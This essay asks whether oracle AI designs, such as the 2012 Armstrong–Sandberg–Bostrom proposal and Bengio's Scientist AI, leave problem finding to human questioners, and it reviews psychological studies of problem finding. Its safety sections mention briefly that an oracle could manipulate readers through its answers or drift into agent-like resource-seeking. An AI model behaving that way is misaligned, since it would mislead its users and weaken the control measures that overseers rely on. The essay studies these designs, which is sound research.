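# Who finds the question? Problem finding and oracle AI

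## Oracle AI and the work it leaves to the questioner

An oracle AI is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. It sends no emails, buys nothing and runs no experiments, so it affects the world only through people who act on its answers. According to the LessWrong wiki, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. AI safety researchers have discussed the design for well over a decade as a way to use a very capable machine without letting it act on its own.

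An oracle AI needs someone to ask it questions. That person or group, the questioner, decides what to ask and judges the answers. Often the question is obvious, as when someone wants to know the boiling point of ethanol. But when a hospital's patients recover more slowly than they used to, or a shop loses its regulars, somebody has to notice, decide that the problem is worth pursuing and put it into words before an oracle can help. Psychologists call this work problem finding, as opposed to solving a problem that someone has already stated. An oracle seems to leave most of it to the questioner, which raises doubt about how much of the result can be credited to the machine.

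### Answering and acting

Oracles are usually contrasted with agents, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. In the paper's account, how far a system counts as an agent depends on its affordances (the range of actions open to it), its goal-directedness (whether it prefers some outcomes to others) and its intelligence. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but it can only act on the board. A weighing scale, an example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), can only display a weight. An oracle's affordances are nearly as limited as the scale's, but its builders make it as intelligent as they can.

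Suppose a traveller has to get to a wedding in another city. If she asks an oracle for the fastest Friday train, it names one. An agent with a bank card and the instruction to get her there might book the train, discover that the hotels are full and start looking for a room further out, even though nobody mentioned hotels. Agents run into unstated problems like this because they act and something goes wrong, but an oracle will tell her about the hotels only if she thinks to ask.

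By 2026 the leading systems mostly run as agents, so the pure oracle describes a design choice rather than current products. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Yoshua Bengio's non-agentic design was that the world wants agents.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the premise that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines. It argues that a system far above that level could steer the future according to its goals, that those goals might be flawed, and that the general problem of making such a system safe has turned out harder than people expected. Restricting what the system does looks easier than perfecting its goals. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

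Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, doubted even that much separation. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, which the LessWrong entry summarises, he argued that all oracles will turn out to be agent-like. He reasoned that only a few of the things a machine could believe are correct, so it needs a process to select them, and a process with that aim could find uses for more computing power and resources. People still dispute what this means for safety. But answering a hard question already involves searching through possible considerations and choosing among them, so an oracle does some of the work of sorting what matters once it has a question to guide it.

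### The 2012 rules for questions

The 2012 proposal requires "informative accuracy" of an oracle, meaning that its answers must be true and must tell the questioner something worth knowing. "The train will come or it will not" is accurate but doesn't help someone waiting for the train. Accuracy can be defined without mentioning the questioner, but whether an answer informs her depends on what she already knows and what she is trying to do. The oracle can only get that information from her or guess it.

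Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide questions for an oracle into predictions and problems. A prediction concerns what will happen, such as how many people in a city will catch influenza this winter. A problem calls for a way to bring something about, such as reducing the number of cases. Closing every school until April might be a correct answer to the influenza problem, but the person who asked would immediately reject it for reasons she never wrote down. The prediction leaves fewer requirements unstated, although someone still had to decide to ask about influenza in that city.

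They also favour narrow, specific questions, and answers that people can check. If someone asks which two primes multiply to 8,633, a schoolchild can confirm the answer, 89 and 97, without trusting the machine. But nobody can check a prediction of what a new tax will do to the birth rate over fifty years until those years have passed. They also suggest publishing a list of questions in advance and letting people vote on it.

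These rules make sense for safety. A narrow question leaves less room for an answer that manipulates the reader, and a public list makes it harder for one user to pursue private ends. But the rules also require people to finish problem finding before the oracle starts work. Someone has to narrow each question down from a wider one, and the people who write the list have to know what they want to know before it goes to a vote. This fits badly with the exploratory dialogue in which people often discover what they meant to ask.

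### What the Scientist AI leaves to scientists

Bengio and his co-authors describe their Scientist AI as similar to earlier oracle designs. It is meant to go further than the 2012 proposal by leaving out goals as well as restricting actions.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data and weights each theory T by how well it fits the data and how briefly one can state it. An inference machine then takes a query, which consists of a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y. It returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories:

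P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data), summed over all theories T.

Suppose two theories of an illness are equally probable on the evidence. Under one, a drug has a 90% chance of working, and under the other, 30%. The machine returns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. It keeps no memory from one query to the next, so the same query always gets the same result. Scientists who develop a line of enquiry over months therefore have to keep track of it in their heads and notebooks, or in software that somebody builds around the machine.

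Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate generator to suggest experiments with a high information gain, which is the amount by which the outcome should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. With two equally probable theories, that uncertainty is one bit. A test removes the whole bit if the theories make opposite and certain predictions, and none of it if they make the same predictions. Humans then perform or simulate the experiment and add the observations to the data, and the cycle starts again.

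An oracle that picks experiments takes over some of the questioner's work, because picking an experiment is a way of picking a question. But information gain ranks experiments only by what they would reveal about theories of the data at hand, so one bit about why malaria relapses counts as much as one bit about why a particular tap drips. Someone still has to decide which question the laboratory should pursue, and to collect the data in the first place.

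In a March 2026 overview from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio now leads this research, Fornasiere and colleagues concede that the component that estimates probabilities cannot, by itself, come up with insightful questions or spot meaningless ones. They add a generator that proposes hypotheses and directs attention to relevant features of the world, while the neutral estimator judges its proposals. LawZero was still building the system at that point, so the generator's intended ability to find good questions had yet to be demonstrated. The researchers also write that the system does not want new understanding. Given two theories that fit the past equally well, it averages across them and does not try to find out which is right. The machine proposed in 2025 could name a test that would separate them, but a person has to want to know the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues approve of leaving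 this to people. They think human questions and interests rightly shape science, and they call that partiality "a condition of responsibility".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), a formal safety argument, draws a similar line. A trained component, the Explainer, generates statements relevant to a given query, so the machine looks for relevant considerations only after a query exists. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might produce a proof sketch, whose soundness the predictor can then assess. Any agency the system needs, including what creative thought might require, goes into separate code that people can audit.

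LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, presents the system as a source of hypotheses for researchers and mentions agentic extensions as a current research direction. An extended system might well find problems for itself. But it would no longer be an oracle in the strict sense, so we could learn little from its success about what a machine can do by only answering questions.

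### Problems without a question attached

This discussion relies on a distinction between presented and discovered problems, which goes back to Jacob Getzels's work in the psychology of creativity. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*, uses it to criticise ordinary tests. A presented problem is one that someone else has already stated. Most school tasks are presented problems, as are many tests of creative thinking, such as listing all the square things one can think of. A discovered problem is one that the solver must first identify and state. For example, a father notices that his daughter has stopped inviting friends home. He has to decide whether there is a problem at all and, if so, whether it concerns the friends or the state of the flat.

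Researchers have mostly studied presented problems. Abdulla searched four databases for titles published between 1950 and 2015 and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding. Researchers who studied problem finding had to give participants a chance to discover a problem, as when psychologists let art students choose the objects they would draw.

An open-ended problem is a task whose goal, relevant facts or test of success is not fixed at the start. A standard example is designing a house. Reed, revisiting Herbert Simon's 1973 account of such problems, notes that the architect begins with no specific criterion for testing a proposed solution, and that the search would have to cover every kind of structure the architect might consider. A client's brief makes the house a presented problem, but it is still open-ended. Simon regarded the difference between well-structured and ill-structured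 problems as one of degree, which makes it easy to misjudge what an oracle has done. Clients could give an oracle the wide-open task of designing a house, but if they ask which of three floor plans gets the most winter sun, they have already done a good deal of the designing and the question is nearly closed.

Along the way, they judged relevance, which is the bearing of a fact or question on what someone is trying to achieve or cares about. For a commuter buying a used car, a damp patch under the floor mat is relevant and the previous owner's surname is not. For a detective tracing a stolen car, the surname may be the only thing that matters. Nobody could tell which fact matters by inspecting the car more closely, because that depends on the person's purpose.

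Questions can also go wrong through their presuppositions, the things that must be true for a question to have a correct direct answer. "When does the chemist on Mill Road open tomorrow?" presupposes that Mill Road has a chemist and that it opens tomorrow. If the shop closed permanently last year, any time given is wrong, and the useful reply is to correct the question. Bengio and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a query asks for the probability of Y given an impossible X. That probability is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which here is zero over zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. They propose that a guardrail should reject such queries.

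That protects against impossible questions but not misdirected ones. If the father asks which board games teenagers enjoy most, his question has true presuppositions and a good answer, but it may have nothing to do with his daughter.

### Two rival claims

Defenders of the oracle can say that this division of labour is workable and already familiar. A pathology laboratory reports on the sample that a doctor sends, and nobody considers it incompetent for not finding the patient. Someone with an open-ended problem can ask a definite question about part of it and use the answer to choose the next question, gradually resolving the problem even though no single question covers all of it. The questioner need not be especially good at this, because quick and reliable answers make it easy to follow a poor question with a better one. People are also well placed to notice problems, since they live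 with the patients or the customers and know what they themselves care about. And if Fornasiere and colleagues are right about responsibility, people should keep that part of the work even if a machine could take it over.

The rival claim is that the questioner supplies the competence credited to the machine. A mother asks whether the new washing powder caused her son's rash, and the oracle correctly says that it probably did. But she had already picked out the powder from everything that had changed in the household that month, which left a question she could almost have looked up. The sceptic thinks this is the normal case, because anyone who asks a question definite enough to answer has already judged which facts belong together and what would settle the matter. In open-ended problems, the sceptic argues, that judgement is most of the difficulty. A test of an oracle doesn't measure this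 judgement, because it begins with a question and scores the answer.

Asking in many small steps does not obviously help the defender, because the questioner must then use her judgement at every step to decide which answer to follow up and when to stop. Asking the oracle what to ask has a similar problem, since she must first describe her situation and choose which facts to include. The laboratory comparison can also be used against the defender, since knowing which sample to send is a large part of what doctors spend years learning.

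The disagreement is partly empirical. If the division of labour works as its defenders say, an oracle should remain useful when a novice with little idea what matters replaces an expert questioner, whereas if the sceptic is right, that change should ruin the results even with the same oracle.

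## What psychologists found when they studied problem finding

The oracle's defenders and sceptics disagree mainly about how much of the work comes before the question. Psychologists have studied that work in people since the 1960s. They usually have participants find their own problem, score how they go about it, and check whether good finders also produce the best results. The best-known study took place at an art school in Chicago, and popular accounts of it differ from the published paper in ways that matter here.

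### Thirty-one still lifes

Jacob Getzels thought that creative scientists stand out less for solving problems than for seeing new ones, but his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, then writing his doctoral thesis in the same department, looked for a way to measure problem finding. He chose to study artists because an observer can watch a drawing develop from blank sheet to finished work without relying on anyone's memory. The two men published their main results in a 1971 paper, which Csikszentmihalyi reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014) with an account of how the study came about.

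The participants were 31 men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each came alone to a studio with two tables. One table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a polished gear shift, an antique book and a floppy velvet hat. The student picked whichever objects he liked, arranged them on the empty table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished, while an observer took notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the students said the process differed little, if at all, from how they usually worked.

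The 1971 paper states that the students had no time limit. An excerpt from Keith Sawyer's 2012 textbook, on the Dutch arts university HKU's web page *Problem finding in art*, also says they took as long as they wanted. But in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, Sawyer writes that they had only one hour and that some explored for 50 minutes and had to rush the drawing. Under a deadline, a student who explores for longer has less time to draw, so it would be impressive if his drawing still came out better. He may simply have put in more work if there was no deadline.

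Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels coded three aspects of what each student did before he began to draw. They counted the objects he touched and scored how unusual his choices were within the group. The book was the least unusual choice, because most students used it, and the lens was the most unusual. They also scored how he handled the objects. He got 1 point if he just carried them across, 2 if he felt their weight or held them up to his eyes, 3 if he experimented with them, for instance by folding the hat into new shapes, and 5 if he did both.

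They coded three more things while he drew. They used photographs taken every six minutes to work out what share of the total time had passed when the drawing's final structure first appeared. They noted whether he switched paper or medium, or went back to rearrange the objects. They also compared the drawing with the objects on the table. A student who copied his arrangement scored lowest, and one who rearranged the objects on the paper and added others that weren't there scored highest.

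Five well-known artists and critics then rated every drawing from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn it. The table gives the correlation between each behaviour and each rating, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Behaviour | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects touched | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
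| Unusual objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Exploration of the objects | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| **Total before drawing** | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Late appearance of the final structure | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Switching materials or rearranging | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Departing from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **Total while drawing** | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that the critics found more original, but exploration was much more weakly linked to craftsmanship. This difference is the study's main evidence that finding a problem is distinct from technical skill. It also makes it less likely that the explorers were simply better at drawing.

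### How far the drawings can be trusted

The critics hardly distinguished originality from overall value, since the two ratings correlated at 0.90. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels therefore calculated how behaviour before drawing related to originality with the other two ratings held constant. They reported a correlation of 0.67, in a table that gives the number of students as 38. That figure is probably too high, because the simple correlations in the same paper imply about 0.46, although they do reproduce the paper's 0.35 for behaviour while drawing. Even at 0.46, behaviour before drawing is still related to originality.

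With only 31 students, the true correlation behind the 0.54 could plausibly lie between about 0.23 and 0.75. Two critics' originality ratings typically correlated at only about 0.31, partly because one critic equated originality with honesty and naivety. Pooling all five critics' ratings raised the reliability to 0.69. Noisy ratings usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the critics' disagreement is not a reason to dismiss the finding.

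Some of the scores come close to measuring originality. If a student draws objects that nobody else chose, or adds things that weren't on the table, his drawing will look unusual beside the other 30 whether or not he found an interesting problem. That probably inflates the 0.61 for departing from the arrangement, the highest figure in the table. The number of objects a student touched and the way he explored them are better evidence, because the critics couldn't see either in the finished drawing.

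The least expected result is that the students who took longest to settle on a problem made the best drawings, according to the excerpt on the HKU page. Looking back in 2014, Csikszentmihalyi describes two kinds of student. Some had a clear idea from the start, often taken from art history, and their drawings were recognisable from the first strokes. Others let the drawing develop as they went, including one who chose the grapes because he had spent his summers at an uncle's vineyard. Csikszentmihalyi recalls that the critics preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their beginnings.

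But the measure closest to this story, how late the final structure appeared, was almost uncorrelated with originality in the 1971 paper (0.08). With a sample of 31, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, so the story may still be true. But the paper doesn't support the advice people often draw from it, to put off settling on a problem for as long as possible. Originality was correlated with how the students handled the objects and what they did to the arrangement, and someone could do both fairly quickly.

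### After art school

The researchers went back to the students about five years after graduation and published the results in their 1976 book, *The Creative Vision*. According to Sawyer, they traced 27 of the students and compared their careers by gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. The problem finders had done far better, and eight of the 11 students who had scored lowest on problem finding had left art.

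Accounts of the follow-up differ too. According to Sawyer's textbook, the researchers traced all 31 students and found that about half had given up art. If half left for reasons unconnected with problem finding, we would expect five or six leavers among any 11 students. Eight is only two or three more.

Persistence is the obvious alternative explanation. A student who quickly loses patience with an awkward arrangement may also lose patience with an art career, and his low exploration score would then predict his leaving without having much to do with finding problems. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi anticipated this objection. *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, Kovar's 1983 dissertation on Chicago artists, quotes their reply that those who lasted were "not merely luckier or more persistent" but also had a problem-finding orientation.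 They accepted that this orientation did not ensure success, since artists also have to earn a living and win critical recognition. Kovar thought it unclear whether problem finding helped artists overcome those obstacles. It might, for example, help an artist make good work without helping him get it shown.

A later follow-up, 18 years after graduation, makes career success look like an even rougher measure. Csikszentmihalyi writes that some of the most promising students were by then in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a plumbing contractor in New Jersey. In the wider project, women had outscored men on the creativity tests and been rated higher by their teachers, but by the follow-up none of the women was known professionally, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. *Pondering the Riddle of Creativity* (Goleman, 1992) reports that the follow-up covered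 200 artists and that those who had most enjoyed painting for its own sake were the ones who stayed with it. Neither account connects the later careers with the still-life scores.

These results convinced Csikszentmihalyi that nobody can explain creative success from the person alone, because a small group of experts in each field decides which new work counts. The still-life study already depended on such a group, since its standard for what makes one problem better to pursue than another came from five critics. He and Getzels wrote in 1971 that the results might hold only in a culture that prizes originality, and that for most of history people had probably thought originality got in the way of great work.

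### Writers and list-makers

Michael Moore adapted the experiment for writing in *The Relationship between Problem-Finding and Originality, Craftsmanship and Aesthetic Value* (1982). He took eight middle-school students identified as creative by their teachers and on two other measures, and matched them by sex, school year and IQ with eight who had not been. Each student wrote something inspired by 15 objects on a table. The creative students handled more objects, chose more unusual ones and spent longer preparing to write.

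*Problem Discovery, Divergent Thinking, and the Creative Process* (Runco and Okuda, 1988) summarises a 1985 article by Moore with similar findings. Because the children were matched, general intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference. But Moore began with children whom adults already considered creative, so he showed that such children explore more, not that exploring improved their writing. The creative essays were also longer, which again might reflect effort.

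Runco and Okuda tried to separate finding from solving within a single test. Their participants were 29 teenagers on a summer programme in mathematics and science, who took three tests of divergent thinking, meaning the ability to produce many different ideas. In each test they answered three presented problems, such as naming all the things they could think of that move on wheels. Then they made up a problem of the same kind and answered that. They gave more answers to their own problems on all three tests:

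| Test | Average ideas per presented problem | Average ideas for their own problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of a category | 15.9 | 25.3 |
| Uses for an object | 10.9 | 17.9 |
| Similarities between two objects | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The extra ideas are less impressive than they look, because the instructions for the category test were to choose something that would make thinking of ideas easy. A teenager who knew a lot about dogs could pick dog breeds. Choosing a convenient problem takes some judgement, but a different sort from choosing a problem worth solving.

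The correlation between the two kinds of score is more informative. It averaged 0.32, which suggests that the teenagers who did well on their own problems weren't always the ones who did well on other people's. Runco and Okuda also found that scores on the self-made problems explained 9% of the variation in a combined measure of creative activities, beyond what scores on the presented problems explained. The teenagers reported their activities themselves, on a checklist. The researchers also weighted the combined measure to match the test scores as closely as possible in the same 29 people, which tends to make a relation look stronger than it would in a new group.

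Other researchers found less separation. Wakefield asked 23 fifth-graders to say what various figures might be, including one they drew themselves on a blank card. Their scores on their own figure and on the standard ones correlated at 0.75. Runco and Okuda, drawing on Patricia Arlin, suggest that problem finding becomes a distinct skill only in adolescence. Arlin argued in 1975 that it belongs to a stage of development beyond ordinary problem solving, which people reach only after they can reason abstractly. In the dispute that followed, which Kovar describes, Cropper and colleagues repeated Arlin's experiment and found some good problem finders among people who had failed the solving tasks. If they were right, someone can be good at finding problems without being good at solving them, which Arlin's theory rules out.

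Researchers often measure problem finding by counting the problems people list. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) asked 90 sixth-graders to write down as many problems as they could, real or imaginary, about areas such as home and school. The children also listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, and things they saw in abstract shapes. The number of problems correlated at 0.70 with the number of uses, but at only 0.14 with the number of things they saw in the shapes. So the test may largely have measured how readily a child produces long lists in words.

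The number of problems a person finds is a poor guide to how good those problems are. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues review an earlier study of 60 undergraduates in which those with higher divergent thinking scores came up with more problems (0.41) but not better ones (−0.08).

In *Problem Finding and Creativity*, Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018) pooled the results of 40 studies, with 6,649 participants in total, in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. This correlation is real but modest, accounting for about 5% of the differences between people in creativity, and is well below the art students' 0.54. The results also varied widely between studies, depending among other things on the participants' age and the field in which they looked for problems. I think this variation suggests that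 "problem finding" covers several abilities, and Abdulla and colleagues similarly describe it as a set of processes.

### Restating a problem first

None of this shows that finding a better problem leads to better work, because nobody assigned people to explore more or less. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels themselves warned readers not to infer that touching many objects causes originality.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning some people to restate a problem before they solve it. Redmond, Mumford and Teach did this in 1993 with students working on a marketing task. Students who first thought about how to formulate the problem produced better and more original solutions. Roni Reiter-Palmon and colleagues have also studied the effect of restating a problem. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues cite research suggesting that training in problem finding does more for creativity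 than training in other parts of the process.

These experiments are better evidence about cause than anything from the art school, but they concern question formulation, the last part of problem finding. The experimenters supplied a problem, and the participants only had to restate it. A manager who tells her staff to restate "our advertising isn't working" before they start may well get better advertisements. But if the product is driving customers away, she needs somebody to notice that, and she has told her staff to restate the problem on the assumption that it lies in the advertising.

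### Problem finding comes in degrees

The art students had a lot of freedom, but the researchers had already told them to draw a still life and given them the objects and materials. Participants in the later studies had less of the problem left to find.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the participants had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels | 27 objects, drawing materials and the task of drawing a still life | Which objects to use, how to arrange them and what to make of them |
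| Moore | 15 objects and the task of writing | Which objects to use and what to write about |
| Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues | An area of life and the instruction to list problems | Particular problems within that area |
| Runco and Okuda | The kind of list to make | A category, an object or a pair of objects |

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels describe a continuum from presented to discovered problems. A problem's place on it depends on how much of the problem is stated at the start, how much of the method is already known, and how far people agree on what counts as a good solution. Runco and Okuda concede that their own discovered problems were "not entirely discovered". They distinguish recognising that a problem exists from defining it, and say their test concerns defining.

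The researchers asked the art students for a drawing and the sixth-graders for a list, so nobody in these studies had to notice that something was wrong. By contrast, when patients at a hospital begin to recover more slowly, the staff may not notice, and if they do, nobody gives them a set of possible causes to choose from. So the research mostly covers the middle of problem finding, when people already know roughly what they are working on, and very little of the beginning.

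This complicates both claims about oracles. Someone can ask a definite question without having done all the finding, contrary to what the sceptic thinks. "Draw a still life from these objects" is a clear request, yet it left the students enough to find that critics could tell the results apart. A request that open leaves an oracle some finding to do as well. But the defender can't take a good response as proof that the oracle found the problem, because the questioner may have chosen what it had to work with. We have to look at what the request already contained before deciding who deserves the credit.

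### What carries over to machines

In people, problem finding and problem solving overlap but are not the same ability. The split between originality and craftsmanship in the drawings and the weak correlation among Runco and Okuda's teenagers both support this, although Wakefield's younger children showed a much smaller gap. The case for separate abilities is reasonable, but it relies on small samples and, in many of the studies, on counting ideas.

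Finding and solving also overlap in time. Students who explored a lot before drawing tended to keep exploring while they drew, with a correlation of 0.34 between the two totals. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi came to see solving as a stage that still includes finding, because people often have to redefine a problem before they can finish with it. This is another difficulty with the narrow questions that the 2012 rules favour. A student could stop drawing and swap the book for the prism, but a questioner with a fixed question has to wait for the answer before she can change anything, and she may not realise from the answer that she should.

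The correlations don't carry over to machines, because they describe how people differ from one another. Among people, fast runners tend to be good jumpers too, but a car is fast and can't jump at all. Similarly, a system might solve problems far better than any art student and be hopeless at finding them, or be excellent at both, and a figure of 0.32 from 29 teenagers doesn't help us guess which. The drawings also don't settle whether a machine could find problems without a motive, or whether a program given the right data makes a discovery, which Csikszentmihalyi and Herbert Simon later disputed.

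Giving the psychologists' tests to an oracle wouldn't help much either. A program can list thousands of problems about home and school, so it would easily beat every sixth-grader on the number of problems. But we already know from the undergraduates that a long list needn't contain good ones. Someone would still have to go through the list and decide which problems, if any, were worth working on.

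## From a situation to a question, step by step

More of a hospital's patients are being readmitted within a month of going home. A few weeks after the rise, a manager asks an oracle whether visits from a nurse would help patients take their medicines properly, and the oracle correctly answers yes. By then, one person has noticed the rise, another has decided that it matters more than the broken lifts, and a third has chosen to focus on medicines. Any of them could have made a mistake, and the oracle's correct answer would not reveal it.

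Most of the psychologists' experiments began after the researchers had supplied the task, so they couldn't show how people get from a situation to a question. A questioner's contribution is easier to see when it is divided into five steps: noticing, selecting, framing, specifying and judging. The first four make up problem finding, and judging comes after the answer. Psychologists study specifying as question formulation.

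| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Observations, and an idea of what is normal | A suspicion that something is amiss | Nobody sees the change, or people see one that isn't there |
| Selecting | Several suspicions, and limited time and money | One problem to pursue | People pursue something trivial or hopeless |
| Framing | The problem, and what people know about similar ones | The explanations and actions to consider | The true explanation or the best action is missing |
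| Specifying | Those explanations and actions | A question that has an answer | The question is vague, assumes something false or makes no difference to what anyone does |
| Judging | The answer, and the need behind the question | A decision to act, ask again or go back a step | People accept a correct answer that doesn't meet the need |

### Noticing and selecting

People notice that something is wrong when it differs from what they expected. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gives an example from his own life in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987). As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. Two parts of the administration kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and paying activity leaders. Simon had learned in economics that the last dollar spent on each should do equal good. He saw no sign that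 anyone was thinking this way, and on reflection he couldn't see how anyone could. That surprise led him to ask how people decide when they can't calculate the best option, a question he was still working on 52 years later. He writes that without the economics, what he saw in Milwaukee would have looked entirely natural.

A ward manager who hears that 14% of a hospital's patients are readmitted has reason to worry if she remembers a rate of 11%, but a visitor who doesn't know the earlier rate has none. The hospital could program software to send an alert when the rate passes 12%, so that nobody has to watch for the rise. Somebody would still have to decide to track readmissions and set the limit at 12%. An oracle AI doesn't receive the figure unless somebody includes it in a question.

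Most organisations have more suspicions than they can follow up, so they also have to choose which to pursue. In *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, Root-Bernstein uses "problem finding" more narrowly than most psychologists do, to mean identifying the most important and tractable problems among many. He contrasts it with problem invention, seeing an important and tractable problem where other people don't. A hospital board that picks readmissions from a list of 30 complaints is finding a problem in his sense. A pharmacist invents one by realising that patients take double doses because the box and the leaflet use different names for the same drug.

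Root-Bernstein thinks that inventing a well-behaved problem is often much harder than solving it, and he mentions Nobel laureates who got credit for questions that others never thought of or were too timid to ask. That would support the sceptic about oracles. But he concedes that most of the small literature on the subject is anecdotal, and the anecdotes are about people whose questions led to success. Nobody keeps a list of scientists who asked equally unusual questions and failed, so we can't tell from the laureates how much of their success came from the question.

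His definition does show one difficulty with selecting a problem. A board can't judge whether a problem is tractable without some idea of what might be causing it and what could be done about it, so it has to do a little framing before selecting one.

### Framing an ill-structured problem

Once the managers have chosen readmissions, they have to decide which explanations and actions to consider. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, explains why this can be hard. For Simon, a well-structured problem has a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. The solver can describe the starting point, the goal, every position in between and every permissible move, and can fit anything learned along the way into that description. If the problem involves the real world, the solver can also use the description to predict correctly what each action will do.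 All of this takes a practical amount of computing. An ordinary sudoku is a well-structured problem. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features, and the hospital's problem lacks nearly all of them.

Simon thought that very few real problems are well structured. Even in chess, where a best move exists in principle, a program can't calculate far enough to be sure of finding it. It has to maximise a rough score instead, and start again when the opponent does something unexpected. He concluded that problems start out ill structured and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

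This sounds like the sceptic's argument, but Simon rejected the claim that the real problem solving happens during the preparation. Repeating a point he had made with Allen Newell, he argued that if the claim were true, someone given several tasks of the same kind in a row would find only the first one difficult, because she could reuse the preparation for the rest. But a person who has solved one sudoku can still find the next one difficult. Simon did accept that people spend much of their effort structuring problems. His argument refutes the extreme version of the sceptic's claim, that the solver contributes nothing. The argument is weaker for a hospital, where the next problem may be an outbreak of norovirus or a shortage of porters, and last month's preparation is of little use.

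Simon also described how a solver could do much of the framing for itself. An architect doesn't begin with a complete list of what a house requires. When she reaches the heating, she remembers that it has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, and for a while she has a fairly well-structured problem. In Simon's model, one process works on a small problem while another notices features of the situation and fetches relevant knowledge from memory, which changes the problem. He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. The admirals set the speed and the armour, and specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signals added their requirements as the design progressed. About 14 departments influenced the final arrangements.

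Simon saw no reason why a machine would need a new kind of process to work like this. The main thing the programs of his time lacked was a very large memory. Today's language models have something like one, so on his account they should be able to do a good deal of framing.

In this model, framing fails when nothing in the process brings a requirement to mind. The requirement then has no effect on the design, and the architect may never find out what she missed. Simon allows for new information from memory, instructions and the outside world, but an oracle can't go and look at the outside world. It might remember that hospitals sometimes change how they count readmissions, but it can't discover that this hospital did so last spring unless somebody tells it.

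Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, were less hopeful about problems of public policy. They called these problems "wicked" and argued that the difficulty lies in formulating them. They thought a policy couldn't meaningfully be correct or false, because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. A finance director may see a readmission as a wasted bed, while the patient's daughter is grateful that the hospital took her father back. More data about why he came back wouldn't settle which of them is right about what the problem is. An oracle could help each of them with the problem as they see it and explain where they disagree. But there may be no fact about which problem the hospital should work on.

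I think the readmissions problem is partly ill-structured in Simon's sense and partly wicked. What caused the rise is a factual question, even if the managers haven't thought of the right cause yet, and a large memory would help them find it. The wicked part is deciding how much the hospital should sacrifice to bring the figure down, which is not a factual question.

### Solving the wrong problem

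When people frame a situation badly, they may do excellent work on the wrong problem. Statisticians already had names for two kinds of error, seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added an error of the third kind, the probability of having solved a different problem from the one that needed solving.

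Kilmann and Mitroff, in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, connect this error with professional training. They describe consultants who look at the same situation and each find a problem from their own field. An industrial engineer blames an inefficient flow of materials, while others blame the organisation's structure. In the hospital, the pharmacist would probably suspect the medicines, and the person in charge of beds would suspect that patients are going home too early. Mitroff and Bonoma extend the idea to research, where the error is running the wrong experiment.

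Mitroff and Featheringham thought they could treat the error precisely by considering how the value of a problem state changes across a set of basic ways of representing the problem. This could help a team that can't decide between several representations. But somebody has to supply the set, and if the right representation isn't in it, the team may solve the wrong problem even after calculating that the risk of doing so is low.

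### Specifying the question and judging the answer

Specifying turns something in the frame into a question with an answer. "Is it the medicines?" is good enough for a conversation in a corridor, but a question for an oracle must state which patients and months the manager means, and what would count as a yes. She might ask whether most of the patients who came back in March had taken a drug wrongly. Vague wording can make answers worse, and researchers have measured this effect in language models.

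A precise question can still contain a framing error. "Why did 40 more patients come back in March than in February?" presupposes that 40 more patients came back. If the count rose only because the hospital started including planned return visits in March, the question has no correct direct answer. An oracle with access to the hospital's records might point this out, but one that had only the question would more likely suggest plausible causes.

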